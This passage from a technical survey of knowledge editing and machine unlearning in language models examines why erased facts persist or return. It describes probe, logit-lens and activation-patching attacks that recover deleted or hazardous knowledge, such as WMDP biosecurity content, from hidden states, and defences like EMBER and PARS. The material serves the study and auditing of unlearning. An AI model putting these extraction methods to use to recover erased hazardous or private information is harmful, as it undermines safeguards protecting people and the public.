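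For most of the later components they tested, the contribution to the correct verdict followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which acts against the core in the unedited model. If the core adds 4 logits and a counterweight subtracts a quarter of that, their combined contribution is 3. Deleting the core also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the lead falls by 3 instead of 4. The 1-logit difference looks like a repair, although no component has switched on.

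Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Components whose weights connect them more closely to the core also tended to respond more strongly. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other components. Judging a statement is also a different task from recalling a fact.

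A pure counterweight makes a deletion weaker than its direct effect would suggest, but it can't restore the deleted fact. A component that receives the fact by another route is a bigger problem for an editor. Its independent information belongs to the formula's "own" term, which does not change with λ.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by deleting each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main components. The candidate's score is how much more the output changes the second time. If deleting an attention head changes the output by 0.1 before an MLP edit and by 2 afterwards, the head scores 1.9. An editor who tested components one at a time would probably overlook it.

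### How an edit affects components it leaves alone

Even components whose weights stay the same receive a different input after an edit. Before each attention or MLP block, most current models divide the residual stream by its root-mean-square size. A stream of (3, 4) has a size of about 3.5, so it is normalised to (0.85, 1.13). If an edit sets the second number to zero, the size falls to about 2.1 and the normalised vector becomes (1.41, 0). The next block then receives a larger first number, although the edit didn't change that number directly. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, deleting one direction usually has a much smaller effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to this rescaling.

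The next block may also respond nonlinearly. Suppose an editor projects a direction out of an attention head's output matrix, which removes a vector η from the stream. The MLP in the same layer would have received r, but now receives r − η. Write g for normalisation followed by the MLP. Khemais shows that the MLP's output changes by

g(r − η) − g(r) ≈ −Dg(r)η,

where Dg(r) is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the input alter the output. The error in this approximation grows at most with the square of η's length, provided that g's curvature is bounded. Nothing in the formula forces the MLP's response to be small, or to help the edit.

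Attention then carries the change to other tokens. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives how a head's output a responds to a small change in the normalised vector uⱼ at an earlier token j:

∂a/∂uⱼ = pⱼW_V + pⱼ(vⱼ − a)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d_h.

Here pⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives, vⱼ is the information it passes on, and q is the head's query. W_V and W_K are the head's value and key matrices, and d_h is its dimension. The term pⱼW_V describes the change in the information passed on, and the other term describes the change in how much attention the token gets. Both terms are proportional to pⱼ, so if a head at the last token gives "Venn" only 5% of its attention, a small edit at "Venn" has little effect on that head. The head can still get "Bergen" from another token.

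When an editor changes two layers, their effects need not add up. Let s be the lead of "Bergen" before any edit, s_A and s_B its lead after editing either layer alone, and s_AB its lead after editing both. The cross-layer interaction is

R = s_AB − s_A − s_B + s.

Suppose the lead is 5 before any edit, 3 after editing only layer A, and 4 after editing only layer B. If the effects added, editing both layers would reduce the lead to 2. If the actual lead is 3.5, then R = 1.5, and the two edits together have erased less than the sum of their separate effects.

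Khemais measured these effects in small transformers trained on a synthetic task, across 1,440 combinations of edit and prompt pair. The median cross-layer interaction was 0.59 logits, and the errors from predicting each layer's edit separately had a median sum of 0.31. These two sources of error often partly cancelled, so the median total error was only 0.30.

The theory gives an exact expression for R but no useful limit on its size. A bound on the attention response calculated from the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B was four to six orders of magnitude too high for a single layer, and chaining it through many layers would probably loosen it further. Khemais also states that edits confined to an MLP's output cause no separate prediction error at any depth, but the proof seems to work only for the last layer. When an earlier layer is edited, later layers take the edited stream as input, so their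 contributions can change, but the prediction treats them as fixed. This matters because most erasure edits target MLPs in middle layers.

A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B shows that patching and deletion can give different results in a real model. The model had to work out which of two named people had received an item. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais searched 364 attention heads and MLPs for up to six whose patched outputs would move the model's answer from one name to the other. One head appeared in all five sets and another in four, but the remaining 16 components appeared in at most three. For Anna and Mike, patching six components reproduced the full difference between the two prompts, but setting the same six to zero left 76% of that difference. For the other four pairs, between 17% and 40% remained.

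### Removing the direction of the answer itself

Instead of searching for every component that supplies "Bergen", an editor could try to delete "Bergen" from the residual stream. The "Bergen" row of U gives the relevant direction at the end of the model, but later layers transform the stream, so a different direction may matter halfway through. The Jacobian lens estimates that direction by averaging the effect of small changes over many prompts:

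J = average of ∂h_t/∂h_v, and d = Jᵀu/‖Jᵀu‖,

where h_v is the hidden state at the layer of interest, h_t is the state at a later target layer, and u is the token's row of U. The edit is the usual projection, h − (dᵀh)d.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used 1,000 prompts to fit the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.6-27B and two models that run some of their layers repeatedly. In one experiment, ablating a single direction appeared to have no effect, but an effect appeared when they ablated ten. A concept can therefore affect the output through several directions, so finding no effect after removing one is poor evidence that the concept was absent or unused.

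Averaging over prompts also loses information. In Qwen3.6-27B, when the lens mapped a hidden state 39 layers ahead, its top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. The lens still picked out "Italy" in a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, so it can capture a specific concept even where it describes most of the hidden state poorly.

Recomputation of what an edit removed is easy to see in models that repeat their layers. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times. When Wang and Reid ablated a concept during one pass, the next pass tended to rebuild it, so they had to continue the ablation through every remaining pass. Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers and supplies an encoding of the prompt each time. When the researchers swapped this encoding for that of a similar prompt, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when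 the swap came at repetition 12 of 16. The old answer in the hidden state faded within about two repetitions.

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once, so it can't rebuild a concept in exactly this way. But later attention heads can still read the tokens for Orla Venn and pass on information that later MLPs use to compute "Bergen" again.

### Edited models that return to the old answer

Extra context can also bring back an old answer after a weight edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when introductory text is added before it. In their example, an edited Llama-3-8B stopped naming Joe Biden as US president, but named him again when the prompt began by asking whether he was president.

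The researchers used three kinds of introduction: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question linking the old answer to the subject. They tested ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, the variants r-ROME and PMET, ordinary fine-tuning (FT), and MEND, which trains a separate network to calculate edits. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact. The "edit success" column is for plain prompts in the Wikipedia test, and the other columns show how often the model produced the old answer.

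| Method | Edit success | Old answer after summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 100% | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 98.3% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 94.9% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| r-ROME | 96.6% | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

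Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures are not failure rates for edits in general. If anything, this selection should raise the rates for those three methods relative to the others, yet PMET and AlphaEdit had higher rates on two of the tests. The ranking depends on the model. After a Wikipedia summary, MEMIT had a lower rate than AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B (34.5% compared with 53.6%) but a slightly higher one on Qwen2.5-14B (74.2% compared with 72.6%).

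A model can also favour the old answer without producing it. In a small test on zsRE facts with Qwen2.5-14B, AlphaEdit's edits reverted only 27.3% of the time after a summary, but the old answer was more probable than the new one in 90.9% of cases.

A more serious problem is that all three introductions include the old answer. A model that reads "Bergen" several times may say "Bergen" by copying from the prompt, even if its weights no longer connect the city to Venn. Giving the same introductions to a model that never learned the fact would show how much copying contributes, and testing introductions that repeat an unrelated city would also help. Xie and colleagues report neither control, so the reversion rates alone do not establish that the old fact survived in the weights.

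To find out where the old answer came from, the researchers copied hidden states from the run with the introduction into the run without it. In early layers, copying the state at the subject's last token lowered the probability of the new answer. But the old answer did not build up there, and it consistently ranked below the new one under the logit lens. In later layers, copying the state at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

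The logit lens results suggested that attention was the source of the old answer. MLPs tended to lower the old answer's probability, while some later attention blocks raised it sharply. Zeroing these blocks stopped the old answer from overtaking the new one in the copying test. Xie and colleagues then zeroed only the heads whose outputs gave the old answer a probability above 10% under the logit lens. On Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, the old answer's final probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points but always remained higher than the new answer's.

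They next applied an SVD to each head's output matrix W_O. For an input x, the head writes

W_Ox = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + …

into the stream, where the left singular vectors uᵢ are the directions it can write along. The researchers ranked these vectors by how much removing each one lowered the old answer's probability under the logit lens. In one prominent head of Llama-3-8B, the top 5% of vectors together placed the old answer among the five highest tokens in 64.4% of cases, against 4.6% for the new answer. This comparison is somewhat circular, since the ranking already favours vectors that promote the old answer.

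Ablation is a better test. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, removing the top 5% of vectors from the forward pass lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 48.6%. Since each head in this model has 128 dimensions, 10% means about 13 directions per head. The vectors clearly contribute to the reversion, though there was no comparison with random vectors. But heads that copy "Bergen" from the introduction would produce much the same pattern, in which there is little sign of the old answer at the subject's token and it then appears suddenly at the end of the prompt. The experiments identify a route by which the old answer reaches the output, but they don't show whether the information came from the weights or from the prompt.

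Copying is a less likely explanation for the results of an extension to unlearning. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 50 targets from RWKU, one at a time, then ran an automated search for strings of text that made it answer again. They kept 50 questions that the model refused to answer without the string but answered with it. Attention heads in later layers again promoted the old answer, and removing the top 10% of their singular vectors cut its probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. The strings did not have to contain the answer, but the search optimised them to make the model produce it, so they may have supplied some of the information.

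### Editing the embeddings as well

Edits to MLPs also leave the token embeddings unchanged. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that these embeddings retain some knowledge of an erased concept and make it easier to relearn. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and can be combined with any method that edits MLPs.

To erase Harry Potter, EMBER takes 300 sentences about the topic and 300 neutral ones, and collects the embeddings of all their tokens as the columns of a matrix A. It then approximates A as a product,

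A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a direction that several embeddings share, and the entries of Y give the amount of each direction in each embedding. EMBER limits each direction to 1% of the tokens, so one direction might cover "Hogwarts", "wand" and a few related words. A truncated SVD would give the closest approximation of a given rank, but its directions would usually involve nearly every token.

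It keeps directions whose average coefficient is more than twice as large for tokens found only in the Harry Potter sentences as for tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes what each direction's tokens have in common, without knowing the target, and a separate query checks whether the description fits Harry Potter. On average, fewer than three directions per concept survive. For each affected token t, EMBER changes the embedding to

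eₜ − δ(Y₁ₜz₁ + Y₂ₜz₂ + …),

where the sum covers only the selected directions. With δ = 1, this subtracts exactly what the factorisation found. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200. On Gemma-2-2B, erasure improved quickly up to about 50 and more slowly after that, while on Llama-3.1-8B it levelled off between about 50 and 100. At δ = 50, a coefficient of 1 becomes −49, so the edit goes far beyond deleting the component.

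They tested 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, uranium and the Second World War, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides RMU, they used CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress features linked to the concept, and their own projection method, SNMF. SNMF factorises MLP activations to find directions, then projects them out of the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, often with a strength above 1.

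To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each edited model on paragraphs that discussed the concept but left out direct answers to the test questions. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Method | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 43.4% | 56% |
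| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 29.9% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 32.9% | 55% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 29.2% | 42% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 37.7% | about 44% |

Before any edit, Llama scored 84.4% and Gemma 73.3%. RMU brought Llama down to chance with or without EMBER, but with EMBER the model regained about half as much accuracy after relearning. SNMF with EMBER held Llama's relearned accuracy to 35%, but it also lowered accuracy on related topics from 92.4% to 76.4% and MMLU from 65.0% to 60.4%.

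Only part of this resistance comes from the embedding edit. In repeated runs on five of the concepts, Llama's accuracy after relearning was 67.9% with RMU, 54.2% with SNMF alone and 40.8% with SNMF and EMBER. About half of the improvement over RMU therefore came from changing the MLP method.

It is also unclear whether the embeddings store the facts in question or only identify the subject so that the MLPs can look the facts up. If an edit makes "Hogwarts" unrecognisable, the model may fail to answer questions about Hogwarts even though every fact about it is still in the MLPs. After one such edit, Gemma asked for context when given a question about the main character in Harry Potter, though it could still describe Prince Harry.

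A control experiment by Suslik and colleagues supports this doubt. They replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which removes everything that distinguishes those tokens at the input. Llama still scored 69.6% on the concept questions, versus 45.8% after EMBER alone. If EMBER worked only by deleting knowledge from the embeddings, replacing them entirely should have worked at least as well. EMBER's large subtractions probably also push the model away from the concept. Their direction matters, since random noise scaled to the same size left accuracy at 76.9%.

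Gemma has a further weakness because it originally uses the same matrix for its embeddings and for U. EMBER changes only the embeddings, because even small changes to U badly damaged the model's text. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights could copy the original rows back from U. This would undo the embedding edit exactly, without fine-tuning, and leave only the MLP edits.

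## Reading erased knowledge from hidden states

Someone with a copy of an edited model can examine its hidden state after any layer. If an edit removed "Bergen" only from the output, the word may still be recoverable from a middle layer.

### Deleted answers among the intermediate guesses

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tests whether facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT can be read from hidden states. The paper counts an attack as successful if it produces a list of at most B candidates that includes the right answer. This rule fits an attacker who can try several passwords, or who is willing to harass someone at ten possible email addresses. It also fits a person who has asked for their address to be deleted and would object to finding it on a short list.

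The head projection attack applies the logit lens at several layers and keeps the top k tokens from each. For example, five tokens from each of four layers give 20 candidates. The probability delta attack keeps the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next, because the probability of a deleted answer often rises in the middle layers and then vanishes. Neither attack trains a probe that could have learned the answers itself.

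Patil and colleagues tested 587 CounterFact facts and 454 zsRE facts that GPT-J-6B knew, all with one-token answers. They deleted the facts one at a time by making "dummy" the new answer, and allowed each attack 20 candidate answers. After ROME edits on CounterFact, the better attack recovered 38% of the answers, and a single candidate was enough for 18%. After MEMIT edits on zsRE, the recovery rate reached 89%. MEMIT's edits were also less effective, which may explain part of the difference. When ROME taught GPT-J a false answer instead of "dummy", the true answer was still on the head projection list for 99% of CounterFact facts.

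When the answer is a country or a language, a model that had never learned the fact might often list the right one among twenty candidates. The main experiments include no such model for comparison. Guessing is less likely to explain the 18% recovered with one candidate.

Patil and colleagues then designed two defences, which extend the editing objective to the intermediate layers. The head projection defence adds a penalty at each chosen layer,

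max(0, p_answer − p_k + m),

where p_answer is the answer's probability under the logit lens, p_k is the probability of the k-th ranked token, and m is a safety margin. The penalty disappears once the answer is safely below the top k. The max-entropy defence instead pushes each layer's logit-lens probabilities towards being equal for all tokens. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with 20 candidates.

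| Edit and defence | CounterFact, head projection | CounterFact, probability delta | zsRE, head projection | zsRE, probability delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" only | 36.8% | 37.7% | 36.8% | 59.1% |
| ROME, head projection defence | 4.4% | 20.3% | 31.3% | 56.8% |
| ROME, max-entropy defence | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| MEMIT, "dummy" only | 67.1% | 72.6% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| MEMIT, head projection defence | 19.4% | 38.3% | 53.5% | 72.5% |
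| MEMIT, max-entropy defence | 34.2% | 39.0% | 39.9% | 38.1% |

On CounterFact, the head projection defence worked well against the attack it was built for, but the delta attack still recovered a fifth of the answers from the ROME edits. The max-entropy defence stopped both attacks on ROME edits but was much weaker on MEMIT edits. Even its best results have the same limitation as the tests of REVS, because these attacks and defences read the hidden state only through U.

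### A direction that the output ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a hidden state can hold a lot of information that has almost no effect on the output probabilities computed with U. Their theorem covers both the case described earlier, in which softmax exactly cancels a shift common to all the logits, and directions where the cancellation is only approximate.

Let v be a unit direction in the final hidden state. Moving one unit along v changes the logits by the list Uv. A constant λ shared by all the entries has no effect, so what matters is the largest remaining entry under the best choice of λ:

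ε = min over λ of maxᵢ |(Uv)ᵢ − λ|.

Suppose there are three tokens and Uv = (5.01, 5.00, 4.99). Then λ is 5 and ε is 0.01. If the tokens start out equally likely, moving two units along v raises every logit by about 10 but raises the first token's probability only from 33.3% to 34.0%.

Now let S be the sensitive fact, such as which town Venn comes from. Let C be the prompt and any text generated so far, h the final hidden state, and Z the next token. The theorem splits the component of h along v into an overall average, a shift μ_S that depends on the fact, and noise with variance τ². It then gives a lower bound on what the hidden state holds and an upper bound on what the output reveals:

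I(S; h) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a Gaussian variable. The hidden state must hold more information when the shifts are large compared with the noise, regardless of U, but the output can reveal very little if U barely responds to v.

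If μ_S is Gaussian with variance 4, the noise has variance 1, and ε is 0.01, then the hidden state contains at least 1.16 bits of information about S, while the next token contains at most 0.0006 bits.

The lower bound holds because measuring h along v gives the shift plus noise. The upper bound comes from comparing two possible values of S. After softmax cancels the common part, their logits differ by at most ε times the difference between their shifts. The proof shows that such a small change can alter the token probabilities only by an amount proportional to its square. Averaging over pairs of values then gives ε² Var(μ_S).

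The theorem assumes that the noise along v is Gaussian, and that this noise and everything perpendicular to v are independent of both the fact and the prompt. A transformer can't strictly satisfy this, because the prompt determines the hidden state exactly, so there is no independent noise. The lower bound is zero if S has only finitely many possible values, as a home town does, because the entropy power of a discrete variable is zero.

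A direct calculation avoids the second problem. Suppose "Bergen" shifts the state by 1 and "Turin" by −1, both equally likely, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The sign then identifies the town 97.7% of the time, so the state holds at least 0.84 bits about the town. The general conclusion is therefore sound, but only as a claim about what is possible. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not measure ε in the models they tested, and most of the leaks they found were in earlier layers, so later layers could have discarded the information before it reached U.

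### A new output matrix for every layer

If U no longer translates what a hidden state contains, an attacker can train a replacement, or probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues build one for each layer, starting from the unlearned model's output matrix. They train each probe on 80% of the forget set to produce the correct answers from that layer's hidden states, and test it on the other 20%. To generate a whole answer, the probe picks a token, the model processes the text with that token added, and the probe reads the next hidden state.

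They tested models that had gone through gradient-based unlearning, so the results apply only indirectly to low-rank edits:

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| MUSE, news articles | Llama-2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU |

NPO stands for negative preference optimisation, and SimNPO is a simpler variant. GradDiff trains the model to do worse on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. SURE and SAM are designed to make unlearning harder to reverse.

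On TOFU, nearly all the methods left more knowledge recoverable from the model's hidden states than from its output. On MUSE, the models reproduced almost none of the articles' wording, but probes at many layers recovered a good deal of it. For questions about the articles, probes on the last few layers scored higher than the output for every method. On WMDP, models treated with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored near zero when a language model graded their free-form answers, yet the probes still extracted hazardous content.

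RMU's results depend heavily on the kind of probe. RMU pushes hidden states for the forget set towards a random direction, and Li and colleagues found that linear probes on those states did poorly at choosing among four answers. Models treated with RMU also answer fewer of the ordinary WMDP questions correctly than those treated with NPO (31.2% compared with 42.5%). But the generative probe recovered substantially more from RMU than from NPO. A method can lower multiple-choice accuracy by disturbing the ranking of four options at one position, while hiding a free-form answer requires disrupting every word. Each generative probe only applies a matrix to the hidden state, so a nonlinear probe might recover more, as it can after LEACE.

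### What the probe might have learned by itself

A probe that gives the right answer may have learned it during its own training. This is a real risk for Llama-2-7B, because the replacement matrix has about 131 million entries and was trained on only 80 MUSE questions. Testing on held-out questions prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising those 80 answers.

On TOFU, testing probes on held-out questions does not establish that they read the answers from the hidden states, because a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. If a training answer mentions that an author grew up in a family of Chilean fishermen, a probe could use it to guess the author's birthplace. Holding out whole authors would be safer. The probes also learn what an answer in this dataset looks like, while the unlearned model's own output may be garbled, so part of the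 gap between the probes' answers and the model's may come from style. Running the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set would measure both effects, but Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report this control.

Hewitt and Liang proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They also train the probe on a control task with randomly assigned labels, which it can predict only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is only five points, and the 90% may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model encodes. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

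*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends an additional control for probes that sort inputs into two sets, such as questions to forget and questions to keep. The control is the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets, such as names or sentence length. The paper also warns that when a linear probe fails to detect information at one layer, the information may still be there in another form or at another layer.

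### Training the model against its own probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains probes at four layers to read the forget set as well as they can, and trains the model to make them fail. The model minimises

forget loss + α · retain loss − β · average probe loss.

A probe's loss is high when it reads the material poorly, so the minus sign trains the model to make the material harder to read. The forget loss comes from NPO, so NPO is the natural comparison. Scores are out of 100, and lower is better except in the rows for retained questions.

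| Test | Before unlearning | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgotten answers | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, forgotten answers in 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| TOFU, forgotten answers after relearning | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| TOFU, retained questions | 30.9 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| MUSE, forgotten questions | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE, forgotten questions in 64 samples | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |
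| MUSE, forgotten passages after relearning | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE, forgotten questions after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE, retained questions | 55.2 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

PARS does at least as well as NPO on every test of forgetting in the table. Its clearest advantage is that less of the news text comes back after a short fine-tuning run. But a score of 73.7 with 64 samples suggests that the knowledge was not removed. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, but estimating how many would require a model that was never trained on the authors.

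The paper's summary is more favourable than its tables. It reports "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, but the table lists 13.0. It also says PARS cut relearned passages by 61% and relearned answers by 19% compared with SAM, but the reductions calculated from the tables are about 35% and 10%.

PARS might also draw attention to the text it is meant to remove. On a TOFU test for traces of training data, the original model scores −1.8 and the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, but PARS scores −104.6. The paper treats lower scores as better, but an outsider might take such an extreme score as a sign that somebody had tried to delete the text, as with the abnormally low probabilities that MUSE penalises. The score of a model retrained without that text would be a better target than the lowest possible score.

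### Measuring what remains in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, ask how much information the original and unlearned models still share about the forget set. Their label Y indicates only whether an input belongs to the forget set. A probe can therefore predict Y correctly for a question about Venn without recovering the fact that she comes from Bergen.

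They began with linear probes on the residual stream after each layer. On TOFU and MUSE, the probes could still pick out forget-set inputs after every major unlearning method they tried. To compare the models before and after unlearning, they then split the information that the original model's hidden state h₀ holds about Y into two parts:

I(Y; h₀) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Residual knowledge is the part of the original model's information about Y that is also available from the unlearned model's hidden state, and unlearned knowledge is the rest. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues train two logistic-regression probes, one on each model's final hidden layer, to predict Y while agreeing with each other. The better the pair predicts, the more information about Y the two states share. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU. Forget quality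 is TOFU's score comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, and higher is better.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

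The generative probing study lacked a retrained model as a control. The retrained model's score here is near zero, which suggests that the residual comes from training on the forget set. The score is surprisingly low, however, because a probe might be expected to sort the questions partly by the authors' names, which the retrained model also receives in the prompt.

The bits are best treated as a rough ranking. All the methods start from the same original model, so the two kinds of knowledge should add up to the same total, but the totals run from 0.63 for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. On this Llama, forget quality ranks the methods in almost the same order as the audit by Goel and colleagues, although they argue that it gives false reassurance. The two measures disagree more clearly on Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, where RMU has the least residual knowledge but a forget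 quality of only 0.56, compared with 0.73 for NPO.

RMU also looks much safer here than it did under generative probes. Under those probes, RMU leaked more than NPO on WMDP, which Goel and colleagues did not test. The two studies also looked for different things, so RMU could scramble the signal that marks a question as one to forget and still leave parts of the answers in the hidden states.

Residual knowledge partly tracks how easily attacks succeed. Goel and colleagues tested two known attacks, fine-tuning on a few harmless examples and projecting out a direction linked to refusal. Across the three model families, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of the fine-tuning attack and 0.45 to 0.56 with that of the projection attack. For a standard test for traces of training data, the corresponding ranges were 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44. Goel and colleagues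 call these figures regression coefficients in the text and correlations in the table, so their exact meaning is uncertain, but residual knowledge had the higher figure in all six comparisons.

The same pair of probes can tell a model when to refuse a question. If p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities that a question belongs to the forget set, the risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

With p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.85, the score is 0.82, so the system would probably refuse to answer. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.17, the score is 0.12, because the unlearned model no longer seems to recognise the question. Refusing risky questions raised RMU's forget quality on Llama from 0.72 to 0.83. Anyone running the model themselves could leave out this filter.

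### Letting another model read the hidden state

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the model never uses. Using a language model's own layers to decode the hidden states can avoid this problem. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one Llama-3.1-8B on all the TOFU authors and another on all except those to be forgotten. While the second model processed a question, they replaced its hidden state at the last token with the first model's state from the same layer, then let the second model finish.

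On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since it received the correct preceding tokens each time and many answers contain predictable words. With the transplanted state, it predicted 100%. The second model had never learned these facts, so the missing information must have come from that one vector, and the model's ordinary layers could use it without any extra training. Transplants also work at intermediate layers, which is more informative than success after the last layer, where a transplant would succeed almost automatically. The earliest layer at which transplants work reliably varies widely between inputs, so an edit at one fixed layer may come too late for some facts.

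In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) put an unlearned model's hidden states into the original model, which knows the facts, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls. They repeat this with states from a model trained without the forget set. If, at one layer, the log-probability falls by 0.3 with the unlearned model's states and by 1.3 with the other model's, unlearning has erased about 23% of the information there. The unlearning depth score averages this percentage over the layers, giving more weight to those that hold more of the fact. It runs from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for erasure as complete as in the model trained without the forget set.

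To check the score, Lee and colleagues applied it to 30 small Llama models trained with the TOFU authors to be forgotten and 30 trained without them. Given a random model from each group, the score ranks the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 93% for a measure based on the logit lens. The best cut-off between the groups was 0.77. Of the eight unlearning methods, each at its best overall setting, only AltPO (0.82) and UNDIAL (0.87) scored above the cut-off. AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, and UNDIAL trains it on altered versions of its own predictions. SimNPO scored 0.74, RMU 0.67, NPO 0.62 and GradDiff 0.52.

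Training a model to say "I don't know" gave an erasure score of only 0.25. In one such model, the score was 0.62 for yes/no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other kinds of answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a yes or a no but is unrelated to a particular name, so in that case training changes only the output.

They also found a case where the logit lens overstated how much had been erased. A related method had trained a model not to say that an author writes historical fiction. By the logit lens, the phrase was 80% erased, and completely erased in several middle layers. The patching score was only 21%, because the original model's later layers could still decode the answer from most of the unlearned model's hidden states. Unlearning had apparently moved the information into a form that the logit lens could not detect.

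In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), hidden states pointed in almost the same direction before and after unlearning for the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end. This fits the idea that many methods mainly alter the output. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning at layer 30 left the knowledge readable, while unlearning at layers 9 and 16 cut recall under the logit lens to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. The paper concludes that the knowledge is gone from the hidden states, but the logit lens could have missed it, so a trained probe or a transplant would be a stronger test.

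Similarity between hidden states is even weaker evidence. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ten classifiers retrained without one class, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. On pictures of the forgotten class, a separate retrained classifier had an average similarity of 0.80 to those ten. A method called SCRUB cut accuracy on the class to zero, but the resulting classifier's similarity was 0.52, lower than the original classifier's 0.58. This shows that SCRUB did not reproduce the effect of retraining, but not that the hidden states still hold the class, because a network can rearrange its representations without keeping the information. In Lee and colleagues' test on language models, CKA ranked the model without the forgotten knowledge correctly only 65% of the time,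 compared with 50% for guessing.

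## Undoing a low-rank edit from the trace it leaves in the weights

Someone with the edited model file can also look for the edit itself and try to undo it. This requires no probe and sometimes no knowledge of what the editor wanted to hide. Low-rank edits are often the easiest to find because the whole change lies along a few directions.

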